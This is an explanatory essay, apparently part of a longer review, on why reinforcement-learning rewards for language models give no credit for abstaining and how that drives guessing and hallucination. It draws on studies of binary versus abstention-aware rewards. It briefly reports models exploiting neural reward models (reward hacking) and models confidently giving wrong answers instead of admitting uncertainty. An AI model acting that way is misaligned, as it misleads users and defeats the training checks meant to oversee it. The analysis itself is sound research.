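Developers choose their own training rewards, and when they train models to reason, they usually reward only correct answers. If they do this because benchmarks score answers the same way, then leaderboards discourage abstention through the training reward, and the two are parts of a single explanation for why models guess. If developers have other reasons, models would learn to guess even without public leaderboards.

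### Training, selection and product decisions

Ravikumar distinguishes three levels: the choice among finished models, the training reward, and product decisions. A leaderboard that began to penalise errors would directly affect only the first. In his view, it would affect the training reward only where a benchmark is also used as training data, and it would not affect product decisions, which he leaves to post-training for honesty.

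Training and selection are less separate than this suggests. The Olmo 3 team used benchmark scores to choose its training data, and a developer whose model fell in a rescored ranking could rewrite the reward before training the next one. But the developer would have to decide to do that, even when the benchmark is also used as training data. Ravikumar cites a study by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call tools that were unavailable, although the training data contained no tools. He blames a reward that gave no credit for declining. That reward was part of the researchers' own code, so it would still give no credit for "I don't know" if a leaderboard changed how it scored GSM8K.

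### Where the questions and checkers came from

The recipe for Tülu 3 provides the clearest evidence of a link between binary training rewards and benchmarks. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on answers that a program can check. Exactly half of the 29,946 prompts used for this training came from the training sets of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The rest were instructions with checkable constraints, based on IFEval's list of constraints.

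The team also copied the test conditions, putting the evaluation's worked examples in front of each math problem and judging MATH answers by the evaluation's own matching rules. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0. The team then chose the final 8-billion-parameter model from several checkpoints by their scores on MATH and IFEval. Compared with the version before reinforcement learning, that model gained 3.3 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval, but lost 1.1 on TruthfulQA.

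Benchmarks therefore supplied the questions, the scoring rule and the basis for choosing a checkpoint. However, the team described the three evaluations as relatively straightforward to verify and left more complex checks to later work, which suggests that convenience also mattered. The team also passed up higher GSM8K scores. Some runs reached 89.4%, compared with 87.6% for the released model, but such models tended to do worse on other tests.

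Researchers still borrow from benchmarks when they design training rewards. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) trains a model on GSM8K with 1 point for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, plus a small bonus for format. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains on about 40,000 contest problems from a different collection, but its answer checker comes from the creators of MATH, and it uses the same checker for training and testing. None of its test problems appear in the training data, so a benchmark's scoring rule can pass into training without its questions.

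A leaderboard probably wasn't the motive in either case. The first paper is about learning rates, and that work only required a standard task. A public dataset with reference answers and a working checker saves researchers effort, whether or not anyone ranks models on it. Benchmarks therefore influence rewards by supplying datasets and checkers, which would stay in use even if the rankings changed.

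### Practical reasons for binary rewards

DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains its choice of reward without mentioning rankings. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because a model in long training can learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses (reward hacking). Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

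In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found in its own experiments that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Its earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) favoured rule-based checks wherever possible because they resist manipulation.

The company also chose questions to suit the checker, leaving out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Benchmark designers face the same difficulty and often choose questions with short, checkable answers. Rewards and benchmarks could therefore resemble each other because both rely on easy automatic grading, even if neither influenced the other.

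Developers do not always copy a benchmark's format. According to *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers of that image-and-text model removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that it could not earn rewards by random guessing. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept the multiple-choice format for 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, where a random guess earns between 1/8 and 1/4 of a point on average.

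DeepSeek did borrow from a benchmark for a different reward, one based on preferences rather than binary scores. To train its helpfulness reward model, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers using the judging format of ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts.

The fact that answers are easy to check reliably does not explain why abstentions earn no reward, because a program that can detect the right answer can also detect "I don't know" and give it a different reward. Developers who give abstentions no reward may have copied the rule from a benchmark, may never have considered the question, or may expect that rewarding abstention would do harm.

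### How paying for abstention can backfire

Models often start reinforcement learning unable to solve most of the problems they will later solve. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. If its training problems had been as hard for it at the start as the AIME problems were, and it had gained 1 point for each correct answer and lost 1 point for each wrong one, it would have lost about 0.69 points per attempt on average. Abstaining on every problem would have scored better, and a model that stops attempting problems stops learning to solve them.

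Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from NaturalQuestions, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell, a pattern *KARL* calls the "abstention trap". Early in training, many of the groups of replies that GRPO compared contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always earns the highest reward, however small its advantage over a wrong answer.

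The damage can spread to questions the model can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia and tracked 500 easy questions from outside the training set. Within ten steps, the median probability that the model would attempt one fell from 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of the questions right. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering.

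They also proved why such a model struggles to recover. The push from the reward almost vanishes when the model nearly always makes the same choice, here to abstain, as it does under a binary reward. The penalty for drifting from the starting model might have pulled it back, but that pull shrinks by the same factor. The average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as quickly and began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

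GRPO can also cancel the size of the penalty a developer chose. If a group of eight replies contains one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer gets about −2.6 after the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets about +2.6. A model that seldom answers therefore learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the developer intended a threshold of 90%. Copying a leaderboard's error penalty into the reward may therefore not produce the behaviour the leaderboard rewards.

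Che and colleagues designed their training mixture so that answering every question would lose points on average, and they made the model decide whether to answer in its first token, so ordinary training may be less fragile. The danger is still a plausible reason for developers to keep binary rewards, but a weaker explanation of why they adopted them. DeepSeek does not mention the danger when explaining its reward design, and both of these analyses appeared in 2026, after binary rewards had become standard.

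Researchers have found ways around the problem, but these make training more complicated. Gao and colleagues first train partly with a binary reward, so that the model learns to answer what it can, and later reward abstention only when none of the model's sampled answers is right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search for information, first estimates the model's chance of success on every training question, then uses that estimate to set the abstention reward. It also deducts points when the model refuses too often. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward according to how often the model's attempts succeed.

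### What abstention costs in accuracy

If a reward for abstaining lowers accuracy, developers who care about accuracy rankings have a reason to avoid it. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards that both gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gave −1 for abstaining, while the ternary reward gave 0. They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on four datasets, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows averages across the four datasets.

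| Model | Correct, binary | Correct, ternary | Wrong, binary | Wrong, ternary | Abstained, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 36.7% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 52.2% | 44.4% | 47.7% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents | 28.6% | 18.6% | 70.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 47.9% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

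The ternary reward cut wrong answers by more than half, but accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than with the binary reward, so an accuracy ranking would put every ternary model below its binary counterpart. Compared with the untrained models, accuracy under the ternary reward rose from 37.7% to 44.4% for Llama with documents and fell by only 1 to 4 points in the other three cases. But a developer choosing between the two rewards would compare the two trained models.

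A lower reward for abstaining reduced accuracy less. On CRAG with documents, Llama trained with a binary reward answered 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it answered 57.7% correctly and 26.9% incorrectly, and abstained on 15.4%. Raising that reward to 0.5 cut wrong answers to 15.8% but lowered accuracy to 50.5%.

The same ternary reward reduced accuracy far more when Gao and colleagues tried it. On NaturalQuestions without documents, their Llama model got 56.3% right with a binary reward and 34.9% with the ternary one, a drop of 21 points. Wei and colleagues saw a drop of less than 4 points with the same model on the same test. Gao and colleagues had trained on NaturalQuestions rather than CRAG, so the choice of training questions may explain much of the difference. Gao and colleagues' own method recovered part of the loss, with 42.7%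 right, 16.7% wrong and 40.6% abstentions.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that a small penalty for wrong answers barely reduced accuracy in mathematics. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a negative amount for an error. Without a penalty, their Qwen3.5 model got about 88.5% of the MATH problems right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. Losing 0.9 percentage points could lower the model's place in a close accuracy ranking, but a developer might well accept that to remove nearly half the errors. At a penalty of 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but accuracy dropped to about 63%.

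The same researchers trained a smaller model on logic puzzles in which the solver must work out who is lying. Penalties of 1 to 5 points cut errors from about 15% to below 2%, and the models abstained much more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. A penalty of 20 led to constant abstention. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles reached 97% early in training and later fell to 10%, so a developer who stopped training early might have mistaken a temporary phase for collapse.

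Abstaining can even raise accuracy if the model can try again. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% right on the first attempt, compared with 83.7% for the model trained without a penalty. When the researchers asked it again after each abstention, its accuracy rose to 92.5%. An accuracy ranking that allowed retries would therefore place it above the model trained without a penalty, though the retries take more computing power.

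Much also depends on the model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and the researchers varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
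|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

With a reward *r* for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. When *r* is −0.5, this threshold is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, so it makes sense that neither model abstained. When *r* is 0.3, the threshold is 65%. Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions before training, so answering every question would have given an average reward of about −0.06, compared with 0.3 for always abstaining, which made its constant abstention close to the best policy under a badly chosen reward.

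Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen answered 67.5% of questions correctly. Its accuracy was lower after training at every setting, including the one where it never abstained, so abstention cannot explain the whole loss. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Granite behaved differently on MATH, where it had to write its own answers. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it got 66% right and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it before reinforcement learning, on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and set the abstention reward at −0.5. This version abstained on 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong, but only 35% right. A developer choosing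 by accuracy would keep the version that never abstained.

Accuracy did not fall when training required an answer every time and rewarded the model for stating its confidence accurately. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer mathematics questions and state its confidence in each answer. They used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, which was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome. A wrong answer lost 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the model states its true chance of success, *q*, its average reward is *q*², so getting more questions right always raises the reward.

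| Test | Accuracy, binary reward | Accuracy, confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | 36.1% | 39.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.8% | 62.1% |

The gains may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a loss. The model abstains only when its operators set a threshold and withhold answers below it. At a threshold of 50%, it would give wrong answers to at most 22% of the BeyondAIME problems and abstain on at least 39%. A developer could enter such a model in an accuracy ranking with the threshold at zero and sell it with a higher one. A developer using the two-answer method in the *Nature* experiment could not avoid a penalty this way, because every right answer the method discards would lower the model's accuracy score.

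The model's judgement transferred only partly to factual questions. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 5.8%, and at the same threshold it would answer at least 40% of the questions wrongly and abstain on roughly half. Abstaining on every question would have been much closer to ideal.

Rankings with several stated thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would be harder to train for. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty suits a model to only one trade-off between accuracy and abstention. Wu and colleagues varied the threshold at random, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. The model's behavior barely changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even when the threshold was zero, so its accuracy often fell below that of the version trained with binary rewards. Mohamadi and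 colleagues had only weak success training one model for several penalties. Developers who wanted to respond to a new ranking might therefore need time to learn how.

### What each explanation predicts

These experiments changed the reward while the public rankings stayed the same, and abstention usually changed with the reward. Both main explanations predict this result. Those two explanations, and the view that users' dislike of abstention matters most, make different predictions about what developers would do next.

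| Explanation | If only the rankings begin to penalise errors | If only the reward begins to favour abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards follow leaderboards | Developers change their rewards, and later models abstain more | Models abstain more but lose places for accuracy, so developers restore the old reward |
| Binary rewards have technical causes | Rewards stay the same, and abstention changes little | Models abstain more, and developers keep the new reward if training stays stable |
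| Users dislike abstention | Abstention changes little | Models abstain more until ratings or use fall, and developers then reverse the change |

New rankings could also influence which checkpoint developers release without changing the training reward. Developers could then respond quickly by releasing a more cautious checkpoint, but only if training had produced one. If a binary reward had eliminated abstention from every candidate, the new rankings would make little difference. Changing the reward would take longer to have an effect, since only models trained afterward would reflect it, but the effect could be much larger.

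If binary rewards spread because they are convenient, publishing a popular training set with a checker that scores wrong answers and abstentions differently should work better than either of these interventions. Researchers who reuse such tools would adopt the new reward by default, even if every leaderboard still ranked models by accuracy.

Ravikumar expects that training methods that reward abstention will not be widely adopted as long as the main evaluations give it no credit. He would reconsider his claim that benchmark reform is necessary if post-training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable test of abstention. That result would show that the training can work, but it would not explain why developers choose the rewards they do, since they might still avoid the training for fear of losing rank.

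The January 2026 change to Artificial Analysis' index is the closest example of a change to a ranking alone. Afterwards, some developers' hallucination rates rose and others' fell. Unless outsiders know whether any of these developers changed their training rewards, they cannot tell whether a developer tried to train for abstention and failed or decided not to try.

OpenAI provides a partial example of the opposite case. Before that index counted hallucinations, the company rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks, so a developer can change a reward without being prompted by a new ranking. But a model loses no correct answers by giving up on an impossible task. A harder test would be whether a developer, after seeing the accuracy scores, kept a reward that made its model withhold some answers it would have got right, as the ternary reward did in *TruthRL*.
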